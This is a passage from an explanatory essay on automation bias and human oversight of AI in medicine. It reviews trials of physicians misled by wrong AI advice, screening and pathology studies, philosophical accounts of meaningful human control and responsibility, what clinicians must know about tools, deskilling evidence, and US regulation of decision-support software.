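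*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an earlier trial, for which researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases, with no warning. The physicians with the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Since half of their cases came with sound advice, the loss on the other half may have been about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When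 AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Both groups in that trial had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the misled physicians would have done better on their own. Another experiment suggests they would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

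Researchers used to cite a starker result from 2023, when Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

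However, the researchers had written the suggestions themselves instead of using an AI product, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often. Later experiments with working language models have confirmed that wrong advice misleads experts, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases overall, but in only 2 of 25 when the citations looked weak. The later work also shows that the way advice is presented changes how often doctors catch a mistake, which gives hospitals more to act on.

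### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

In written tests of diagnosis, a human reviewer often doesn't improve on an unreviewed system, though even a reviewer who misses many errors might. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Everett and colleagues published in 2026. Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they didn't reliably do better than the AI alone. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies which found that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two.

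In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was stronger and improve it when the human was.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial from Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it,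 but they took longer and again didn't automatically outperform the model.

Automation bias can't fully explain these results, because a doctor who copied every answer from a better system would match its performance. Doctors also reject good advice. According to Medical Economics, people tend to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The same group of reviewers can therefore be too trusting in some cases and too sceptical in others.

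These results undermine the assumption that giving a doctor the final say reliably makes decisions more accurate. They don't show that hospitals should dispense with doctors, because written cases leave out the physical examination and the conversation with the patient, and a score for diagnosis measures only one of the reviewer's jobs.

### Where the combination does well

The most impressive results come from programmes that give people and machines different tasks. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, software gave each mammogram a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also advised the radiologists as they read.

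According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. False alarms did not rise significantly, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant.

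Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the software's results from the radiologists so the software couldn't influence their initial readings. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither had noticed anything, which gave them a chance to catch a cancer they had missed. This arrangement also did better than conventional reading.

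Pathologists have had good results with a more ordinary arrangement, in which they see the AI's prediction and then decide. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI assistance made accuracy worse in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). In 12 of these, the pathologist had adopted an AI error. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it had few opportunities to mislead anyone. Those 12 cases were a tenth of its errors, and a less accurate system could lead the same pathologists into many more mistakes.

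These trials offer a way around the dilemma. A radiologist in the Swedish programme couldn't know whether the software had been right to send a particular mammogram to a single reader. But researchers had tested the whole arrangement, including the software, the radiologists and the rule for dividing the work, and women fared at least as well under it. That evidence can justify a hospital in adopting the arrangement and a radiologist in working within it, and this justification doesn't depend on any single approval. The evidence doesn't justify a hospital in using the same software in some other way.

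The screening trials found that women were better off when radiologists used the software than under the previous system, which is what the people running a screening programme most need to know. Because the comparison was with ordinary practice, the trials don't show that the radiologists improved on what the software would have done alone.

### Negligence and deference

An expert who follows wrong advice may have failed in different ways. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls it weak automation bias when someone follows a system without looking at accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias when they look at such evidence but still follow the system because they trust it more than it deserves.

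In one simulation, medical students prescribed drugs with advice from software. When the advice was wrong, the students made many more errors, partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. This resembles the negligence of Clifford's shipowner, who sent his ship to sea without checking that it was safe.

Strong automation bias is stranger. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked for years, both well-known warning signs. He thinks the nodule is probably not benign, but he discharges the patient without follow-up because he regards the system as the greater authority.

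Something like this may happen in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's. These switches improved 29 estimates and worsened 38. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

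Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful switches as automation bias and the 29 helpful ones as successful consultations. This distinction is hard to accept because the pathologists may have had the same grounds for both. An expert who has good reason to think that a tool is usually right when it disagrees with her isn't biased for following it, even if it turns out to be wrong. Without such a reason, following it is a mistake even when it helps. The experiment does show that switching was a poor policy for this group with this tool, since it did harm more often than good.

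Another of their examples avoids the problem. A loan officer thinks that a small-business applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with irregular incomes. This knowledge is a defeater, but he ignores it and defers to the system because it has generally served him well.

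They also argue that deference of this kind fails the person affected. They draw on the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many philosophers hold that respect for human dignity requires a person to make a moral judgement before anyone dies. A reviewer who is there to make such a judgement must be able to justify the decision with reasons about the particular case. If there was evidence against the output, the reviewer can't justify accepting it just by saying that the system has generally been reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues even suggest that an error due to deference is morally worse than the same error by a fully automated system.

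That last claim seems too strong as a general rule, since the patient with the missed cancer is equally ill in both cases. But the deferential doctor's case could be worse because her patient believes that a doctor has considered the warning signs and dismissed them. That patient has less reason to seek another opinion than someone who knows that the assessment came only from a machine.

The demand for reasons about the case also needs a limit. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they can't verify. An oncologist in that position could tell her patient that the system had been right in 86 of its last 100 disagreements with doctors like her, and that she had looked for anything unusual about this case and found nothing. This is a much better answer than "it's usually right", though it is still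 about the system's record.

### Making doubt easier

If experts trust a system too much, designers can make it harder to accept an output without thinking. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss "reflection machines", programs that question the user instead of giving answers. Before the oncologist accepts "high risk", such a program might ask her what else could explain the result, or point out that her patient is much younger than most women with that score. She would have to respond before going on.

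A reflection machine could have blind spots of its own. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people are less likely to defer to it because it asks questions instead of stating facts. This is only partly reassuring, since a question such as "Have you considered the patient's age?" implies that age matters, and a doctor may take the absence of a question about medication as a sign that medication doesn't. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that reflection takes time, which a doctor in an emergency may not have, and that people may learn to type whatever dismisses the questions. They suggest varying the questions and adapting them to what the user has written.

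They also propose building defeaters into the system. If it recommends one diagnosis, it could automatically display the laboratory results that fit a different one, or warn that the data behind the recommendation are unreliable. But too many warnings would overwhelm doctors or lead them to ignore every warning.

The evidence for warnings is better than the evidence for questions. The traffic lights in the 2026 trial were a simple kind of built-in defeater, and physicians who saw them did better. The lights also showed physicians which cases deserved suspicion, whereas a program that displays the same questions with every output leaves them to work that out themselves.

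The evidence is mixed on whether holding reviewers accountable makes them more careful. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or accuracy, but not when they had to account for other parts of the task. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* cites a later review that found that increasing users' accountability had done little to reduce automation bias.

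### Blame without control

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an AI system's decision wrongs someone and no human meets the conditions for being responsible. Adding a human reviewer may not close this gap. It means there is always a named person to hold responsible, but institutions can blame that person even if they had very little control over what happened.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In a 2019 Council of Europe report quoted in Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the phrase for reviewers whose main role becomes "soaking up fault".

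*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* uses the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between being answerable and being accountable. People are answerable if others can reasonably ask them for their reasons, and accountable if they are liable to sanctions when things go wrong. A reviewer in a moral crumple zone is accountable for an output even though she was never in a position to give reasons for it.

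The oncologist in variant B is only partly in this position. She can't explain why the system classed her patient as high risk, but she had time to request the evidence, and her patient can fairly ask why she relied on software she knew nothing about. A reviewer whose employer allows a few seconds for each decision has a better excuse. Jovchevski and colleagues mention reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only seconds on each target proposed by a military system called Lavender. They argue that if the analysts had no time to check, the resulting killings were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Whoever set such a pace bears most of the responsibility for it.

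Incentives can push reviewers towards approving algorithmic advice even when they have time to think. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable. They preferred to use them anyway because this reduced the professional risk of making the decision. If a defendant reoffends after release, a judge who followed the score can cite it to defend the decision.

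*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that the policies can make things worse, because the promise of human oversight lends legitimacy to algorithms that agencies shouldn't be using. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that its proposed form of oversight works, before using it. This asks for evidence at the right stage, because by the time a caseworker is looking at a score, it is usually too late for her to find out whether the agency should have bought the system.

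### What would make human control meaningful?

Many philosophers now ask for human control that is *meaningful* rather than a formality. According to *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026), Braun and colleagues described several aspects of such control in medicine in 2021. A person must be legally accountable, people must have a say in how others use their data, and clinicians must be able to decide when to defer to the system. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio find this account too general to help anyone judge whether a particular doctor is in control of a particular system.

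They adopt an account that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the whole arrangement of people, software and rules to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that what happens to a patient would change if those reasons changed. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved both to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

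The oncologist in variant B fails the tracing condition because she has no idea how well her system works. The tracking condition is more distinctive, and Pozzi and Santoni de Sio illustrate it with NarxCare, an American program that predicts opioid misuse. One woman with endometriosis, a painful condition of the womb lining, had to leave hospital because of a high score, and nobody gave her a chance to explain. It later emerged that her record included medication for her pet.

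Doctors decide whether to prescribe, so there was a human in the loop. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score can face legal liability and even lose her licence. She might catch the error and understand how much pain her patient is in, and still feel unable to act. The patient's reasons had no effect on the outcome, so the arrangement failed the tracking condition however carefully the doctor read the score.

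The main strength of Pozzi and Santoni de Sio's account is that it considers whether anyone can change the decision and how hard it would be for them to try, which a rule requiring a doctor's signature leaves out. However, it doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant or how responsive the arrangement must be. A patient addicted to opioids has reasons for wanting them, but the doctor may be right not to act on those reasons. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that the answer depends on the context, so their account may be open to a milder form of their own objection to Braun and colleagues.

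### Someone who grasps what is at stake

Susienka argues that people would lose something if AI made life-changing decisions, even if it always reached the same conclusions as human experts. A defendant who receives a life sentence is entitled to what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply as moral agents. According to Susienka, this requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the sentence by endorsing it as right for the defendant while appreciating what it will do to his life. An AI system can't do this, and a judge who merely reads out its recommendation doesn't do it either.

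Susienka considers the reply that a person could review the output and override it. She doubts that this is enough, because reviewers are under psychological and institutional pressure to agree, and because reviewing an answer they didn't produce distances decision-makers from the person affected. She concludes that there should be a right to a human decision in at least some cases, and that the public should help define those cases.

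Her argument is convincing about sentencing, where the judge has to decide what the defendant deserves, but less convincing about prediction. Susienka objects that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", but doctors depend on evidence about groups whether or not they use AI. The oncologist can accept a machine's "high risk" rating and still bear the moral weight of recommending chemotherapy, by considering what it would mean for her patient and taking responsibility for the recommendation.

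Susienka also sets aside the hardest cases by assuming that the machine and the experts agree. Suppose that human decisions are less accurate, so that a few more patients in every thousand receive the wrong treatment. Those patients might reasonably say they would have preferred less recognition and better odds. Often patients can have both recognition and accuracy, because a doctor can use an accurate prediction and still talk to the patient about it, but if a hospital employs too few doctors for those conversations, patients may get neither.

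*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* connects this job with catching errors by proposing that doctors treat patients as "fellow workers" who help to interpret a system's output. A patient doesn't need medical training to ask "What is this based on?" or "Does it know about my heart tablets?", and a doctor who expects such questions has to prepare answers. The sepsis patient on beta-blockers might have had a better chance if someone had discussed the monitor's result with her, although she was already confused when she arrived. The proposal is plausible, but the paper doesn't include a trial of it. It works least well for patients who are too ill or intimidated to ask questions.

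### When imperfect review beats none

Defenders of human review can accept most of these criticisms and still insist that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. Whether they are right depends on how many errors she corrects and how many she introduces. Let *e* be the proportion of outputs that are wrong, *c* the proportion of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the proportion of right outputs that she replaces with wrong ones. Her review increases the number of correct decisions only if

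*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

The table applies this to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, using invented figures.

| Reviewer | Correct decisions if the system is right 90% of the time | Correct decisions if it is right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None, or one who approves everything | 900 | 980 |
| Corrects 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of right ones | 922 | 968 |
| Rejects 10% of outputs at random | 820 | 884 |

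The reviewer in the middle row improves the weaker system and makes the stronger one worse, although she is equally careful with both. She would improve the stronger system only if she spoiled fewer than about 0.8% of its right outputs. This may partly explain why doctors so often fail to improve on an accurate AI system in experiments. The reviewer who rejects outputs at random makes both systems worse, so a hospital can't treat frequent overruling as a sign that its oversight is working.

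Counting errors isn't enough if some are much worse than others. Suppose the stronger system's errors are mostly dangerous overdoses, each five times as harmful as one of the reviewer's own mistakes. If she corrects 8 of the 20 overdoses and introduces about 20 mistakes, she prevents about twice as much harm as she causes. Her review is worthwhile even though it reduces the number of correct decisions. The case for review is also strong where she can check an output quickly, as a lawyer can check a citation, because she can then correct many errors while introducing hardly any.

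Another weakness of the defence is that it compares a reviewed system only with the same system unreviewed, when hospitals usually have other options. Suppose that doctors are right 88% of the time on their own, and that their hospital installs an untested system that is right 80% of the time, on the understanding that a doctor will review every output. If the doctors review it as well as the reviewer in the middle row, they will make 864 correct decisions per thousand. That is more than the 800 the system would get right alone, but fewer than the 880 the doctors got right without it.

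The oncologist's hospital in variant B could be in this situation without knowing it. Nobody there has measured how often the system is wrong or how many of its errors she would notice, so nobody can say whether her review makes the patient safer.

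## What must the user know and be able to do?

The number of a system's errors that the oncologist catches depends on her as well as on the system. Schmidt and Blatt hold that the process that must be reliable includes the person who reads the output. So if two people form the same belief from the same output, the one who understands the tool may be justified while the other is not.

### The police officer and the radiation map

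Their rescue robot comes from KIARA, a research project that extends existing robots to help emergency services with hazards such as dirty bombs, which scatter radioactive material. An operator steers the robot from a distance while it measures radiation, and AI software recognises objects and helps it through doors. An operator who accepted the label "door, 100%" without checking it would probably lose only a few minutes if it was wrong, but a mistake about radiation could kill people.

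The robot also draws a map of the radiation around it. The map is currently designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may not show other kinds of contamination in a laboratory. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays, which then don't appear on the map. An officer who doesn't know this could take a blank area for a safe one and let colleagues in before anyone has taken other measurements.

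Suppose two officers use the map in 100 rooms and it is correct in 90 of them. The untrained officer always believes it and is right about 90 rooms. The trained officer has learned to recognise when the map could mislead her, so she withholds belief about eight of the ten rooms where it is wrong. She is also too cautious about five rooms where it is correct. She believes the map about the other 87 rooms and is right about 85 of them, or 98%.

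A hospital therefore can't assume that a tool tested with specialist radiologists will be as reliable when a junior doctor uses it on a night shift. Schmidt and Blatt add that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the stakes, and they would set it very high for the radiation map.

### What the user has to know

Schmidt and Blatt's view suggests a checklist, though they don't provide one. A user can misread a good tool in several ways, and different knowledge protects her against each.

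The user needs to know which task and which patients researchers tested the tool on, because the results may not hold for others. For example, nobody had tested the pneumonia model as a guide to which patients could do without intensive treatment.

She also needs to know how often each kind of result is wrong among patients like hers. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes a junior doctor whose patient is 58 and has had diabetes for 15 years. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, has given a negative result. In its main trial, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. If 5% of the clinic's patients have the disease, about one negative result in 136 is wrong. If 40% have it, about one in 12 is wrong.

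Without such figures, a user may trust a negative result too much. Hanhart and Zohar cite an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. A nurse who didn't know this might have taken the lack of an alarm as a sign that a patient was safe.

Users also need to interpret confidence scores. Suppose a system reads a chest X-ray and displays "85% pneumonia, 10% cancer, 5% tuberculosis". The system has compared the image with images that people had filed under those three labels, and divided 100% between them. The user can't conclude from this that 85 of every 100 patients with this result have pneumonia. If the patient has heart failure, which isn't one of the labels, the three figures will still add up to 100%. The score may also reflect something irrelevant that the pneumonia images had in common,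 like the snow in the wolf pictures.

A doctor can infer "probably pneumonia" from such a display if researchers have followed up patients with scores of around 85% and found that about 85% of them had pneumonia. She can then treat the score as a probability for similar patients. Without such a follow-up study, she risks starting treatment based on a number whose meaning nobody has established.

Even a well-tested score may not show that a patient is unlike the people it was tested on. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a system can give a score of 94% and still be systematically wrong about a particular group of patients or images from a particular type of camera. The user therefore has to recognise warning signs herself, such as a blurred image or a drug that slows the heart. She needs this knowledge to apply most of Lange's conditions for not deferring.

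In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which Hanhart and Zohar also cite, clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased model were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than they had been without predictions. Explanations that highlighted medically irrelevant parts of the image didn't help them. Two thirds of the participants hadn't known that a model could be biased in this way, so many of them probably saw the highlighting without realising that it was a sign of bias.

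### When the tool changes

The user must also know when the tool has changed, because an update can make her experience with it out of date. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls one form of this problem "update opacity", where even experts can't tell why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input.

In one of Hatherley's examples, a doctor sees two patients who are alike in every relevant respect, one before and one after an update to her diagnostic model. She enters the same information for both and gets different diagnoses. This could happen on the same day if she worked at two hospitals that had updated their copies of the model separately. She can't assume that the newer version is right, because additional training data sometimes make a model less accurate, either overall or for a particular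 group.

Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues which found that people who work with a model can do much worse after an update, until they learn how the new version behaves. This can happen even if the update improves the model. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and its user had learned to catch 60 of the 100 errors. Together they were right about 960. The new version corrects 75 of the old errors but introduces 45 new ones, so it is right about 930 patients. If the user still catches 60% of the 25 old errors that remain but none of the new ones, the total falls to 945.

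Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure to draw attention to this risk. An update's compatibility score is the proportion of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 855 out of 900, or 95%. But the score would be the same even if all 45 new errors concerned patients over 80.

Developers could supply that information on what Hatherley calls "update cards", which would list the new error rates and any changes in the training data or known biases. Hatherley doubts that cards would be practical for a model that changes every other day, or that they would explain why a particular patient's result had changed. Developers could still have used one to warn the junior doctor whose triage system changed four days before it misdirected a patient.

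Hatherley argues that it is not a double standard to expect cards for algorithms but not for human colleagues who change their minds, because a doctor can ask a colleague why his advice has changed, and a colleague affects far fewer decisions. Unexplained changes in human advice cause trouble too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and unexplained changes to the guidance on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful.

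### Dividing the knowledge

Nobody could expect the oncologist to collect all this information herself. She must know whatever only she can apply, and other people can know the rest for her.

| Subject | What the user must know | What others may know for her |
|---|---|---|
| Task and patients | Whether this decision and this patient fall within the tested use | How researchers designed the tests |
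| Error rates | Roughly how often each kind of result is wrong in her clinic | The full results and calculations |
| Confidence score | Whether she can treat it as a probability | How closely scores matched later diagnoses |
| Warning signs | Those she might notice in a patient or an image | Every known failure and its likely cause |
| Updates | That the tool has changed, and which of her habits no longer apply | What the engineers changed and how they tested it |

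Schmidt and Blatt think most users must depend on certifiers for the right-hand column. Certifiers are institutions that assess systems by recognised standards while other experts scrutinise their work. Durán and Formanek counted expert knowledge as one source of evidence for reliability, but they meant individual experts, who vary in quality. A police officer can't easily tell which ones are good.

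Certifiers in turn depend on developers for the construction model, the basic record of a system's design. For the radiation map, it would show that the designers had planned for solid sources. A certifier could then test the map in a room with contaminated air, and check that officers learn about this limitation before they use the robot. Schmidt and Blatt want certification to cover the users' training as well as the software. This follows sensibly from their view, because a certificate for the software alone would not cover how the officer interprets the map.

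### Is it enough to know that the hospital approved the tool?

Suppose the oncologist in variant B learns only that her hospital has approved the system. Schmidt and Blatt would probably be sympathetic to her relying on it if a proper certifier backed the approval. They think people in liberal democracies are usually justified in trusting such institutions, because critics are free to expose misconduct.

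Hanhart and Zohar are stricter. They define trust as relying on someone or something while checking less, and think a clinician can have good reason to trust the developers, the regulator and the hospital, all of whom can answer for their decisions. But she should rely on the output for an individual patient without trusting it, and only to the extent that she has validated it. Approval and published results don't by themselves justify relying on it.

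Read literally, this would also rule out relying on blood tests. The more plausible reading is that the oncologist can't tell whether this patient is sufficiently like the people the algorithm was tested on if she knows only that the hospital approved it.

Approval may not even show that the tool is good in general. In the earlier example, an expert who is right 75% of the time should defer to the tool only if it is more than 62.5% likely to be good. If 90% of the tools her hospital approves are good, approval puts the tool above that threshold. But if the committee considered only price and data security, its approval is almost no evidence of accuracy. She therefore needs to know roughly what the committee checked.

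Some institutions also give people reason to distrust them. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) examines this problem together with the opacity of institutions. An oncologist who knew that her hospital had bought a tool in a hurry to save money would have reason to doubt that the hospital's approval shows the tool is trustworthy.

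But a hospital can make some of the user's checks for her. It could set up the software to reject slides from untested scanners, withhold results for patients outside the tested group, and stop working after an update until someone had tested the new version. A user who knew only that every displayed result had passed these checks would know much less than the table requires, but she could still be justified in relying on most results. The software can't check information it never receives, such as a drug the patient bought abroad, so someone still has to ask the patient.

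### Knowledge that nobody can use

A doctor may know all the warning signs and still have no way of checking an output. Hanhart and Zohar discuss a study in which Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital. Only the radiologists who read chest CTs seriously examined AI outputs that differed from their own readings. They could scroll through neighbouring slices, adjust the contrast and compare earlier scans. Radiologists in the other two departments either accepted the outputs without scrutiny or dismissed them. One of these departments worked from a single X-ray of the hand, which offered almost nothing to investigate.

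*Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications* (Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven, 2025) argues that dependence on a system becomes harmful when a professional can't assess an output on the spot and is therefore morally obliged to comply with it, since she couldn't justify the risk of ignoring it. For example, a sepsis alarm might sound for a patient who looks well. The doctor suspects a false alarm but can't show that it is one, and if she ignored it and the patient died, she would have no defence.

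Whether she is really obliged to comply depends on the evidence for the alarm. If the alarm is usually right in such cases, she should act on it, and there is nothing harmful about that. If nobody knows how often it is right, she can't justify the risks of unnecessary treatment either. She may feel obliged to comply only because her colleagues would demand reasons for ignoring the alarm but not for obeying it. Pozzi and colleagues suggest redesigning clinicians' digital environment. A hospital might, for example, display the measurements that set off the alarm or provide a quick second test.

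Checking also takes time. Hanhart and Zohar argue that before buying a system, a hospital should ask what clinicians will be able to do if they doubt a result. They are right that training doctors to check results won't help if their working day leaves no time for it.

### What training should teach

*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles and found little concrete guidance. The articles often recommended digital training but differed on how much doctors need to understand about a system's inner workings. Some held that doctors don't need a full understanding if someone can validate the results.

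Hanhart and Zohar think general lessons in critical thinking are the wrong approach. They cite a 2024 article by Norman and colleagues, who argued that teaching doctors about cognitive biases or encouraging them to reflect doesn't consistently improve their diagnoses. Examining which features of a case support a diagnosis and which count against it does help, because this draws on specific medical knowledge. The Pakistani physicians misled by errors planted in ChatGPT's advice had all been trained to evaluate AI output, so a general warning to be critical may well not be enough.

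Hanhart and Zohar would instead teach doctors about the particular systems they use, and examine them on it. A trainee might have to describe the people on whom researchers tested a system, decide whether her patient resembles them, and name a situation in which she wouldn't rely on the result. She should also be able to explain what the system's agreement with her does and doesn't prove. An examiner can mark these answers more easily than an attitude such as healthy scepticism. Hanhart and Zohar offer a conceptual argument, but no trial showing that doctors with this training make better decisions.

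### Does using the tool weaken the user's skill?

A user needs her own skill to notice when a result looks wrong, and using the tool might erode that skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The centres used the software only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it after they had got used to it.

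Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations.

The comparison wasn't randomised, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The decline persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so it isn't clear that doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published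 in October 2026, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. Scimex, a science news service, noted that the effect on less experienced staff might be different.

A later Norwegian trial did include less experienced doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

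| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. After its removal, neither group performed significantly differently from how it had at the start, so there was no clear sign that the doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting. The trial doesn't rule out a modest decline among the experienced doctors, and its evidence on the less experienced doctors is limited because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

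The two results may be compatible, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Hanhart and Zohar suggest that the software affects how closely doctors look while it is part of their work, and this effect may not last once the software is gone. That would be less alarming than a permanent loss of skill, but hospitals usually install software intending to keep it, and doctors would be least attentive on the day it broke down.

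A loss of skill would also change when an expert should defer. In the earlier example, an expert who is right 85% of the time should defer only if the tool is more than 87.5% likely to be good. If her accuracy falls to 75%, the threshold drops to 62.5%. Evidence that was once too weak to justify deferring would now be enough, although the tool is no better. A hospital that lets its doctors' skills decline can therefore make it more reasonable for them to defer, even though its patients are worse off.

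Trainees may never acquire the skill, a problem Hanhart and Zohar call "never-skilling". They propose that trainees record their own reading before seeing the system's, except when minutes matter or no specialist is available. This takes a little longer, but the trainee gets practice and the patient still benefits from the tool.

### Do we ask this much of people who use MRI scanners?

Durán and Jongsma's remark about MRI scanners suggests an objection. Few doctors who rely on scans have read a study of the scanner's accuracy, so it may seem unfair to expect more of them just because a tool contains AI.

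Much of the list already applies to scanners, though. A doctor who orders a scan should know what it can and can't detect. Radiologists learn that metal implants distort the image, and technical staff test the machine. Hanhart and Zohar make a similar comparison with drugs. A doctor who prescribes one needn't know how to manufacture it, but she must know what it treats, who shouldn't take it and what harm it can do. She can know all this without understanding every step of how the drug works, and the requirements for AI don't include that kind of understanding either.

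In other respects, using AI does require more of the user. A scanner produces an image, and a radiologist with years of training decides what it means. The oncologist's system turns a slide directly into a rating of "high risk", often with nobody in between who has learned to recognise its mistakes. The oncologist can't see an error in a risk score the way a radiologist can often see distortion in a scan. An update can also change which patients the system rates as high-risk without changing the display.

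The objection is stronger when a doctor uses a dozen such systems, because she may not have time to learn the limits of each one. Her hospital could use fewer of them, or build more of the checks into the software. It could also employ someone who knows the systems well. Schuitmaker and colleagues report that some authors expect new specialists of this kind, such as medical data scientists. An oncologist could call one of them about a puzzling risk score, as she would call a radiologist about a scan.

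## What do law and professional rules require?

The law could require an oncologist to have good grounds for relying on software before she acts on its "high risk" result, or it could require only that she approve the result herself. It could also leave the choice to her and intervene only if her patient is harmed. Actual rules combine these approaches, and many apply to the manufacturer or hospital instead of the doctor.

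### Software that lets doctors check its advice

American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check its advice. Congress added the exemption in 2016, and the text is on govinfo, the US government's publications site. The software must display or analyse medical information and support a health professional's decisions, and it must not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors. The makers must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't "rely primarily" on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

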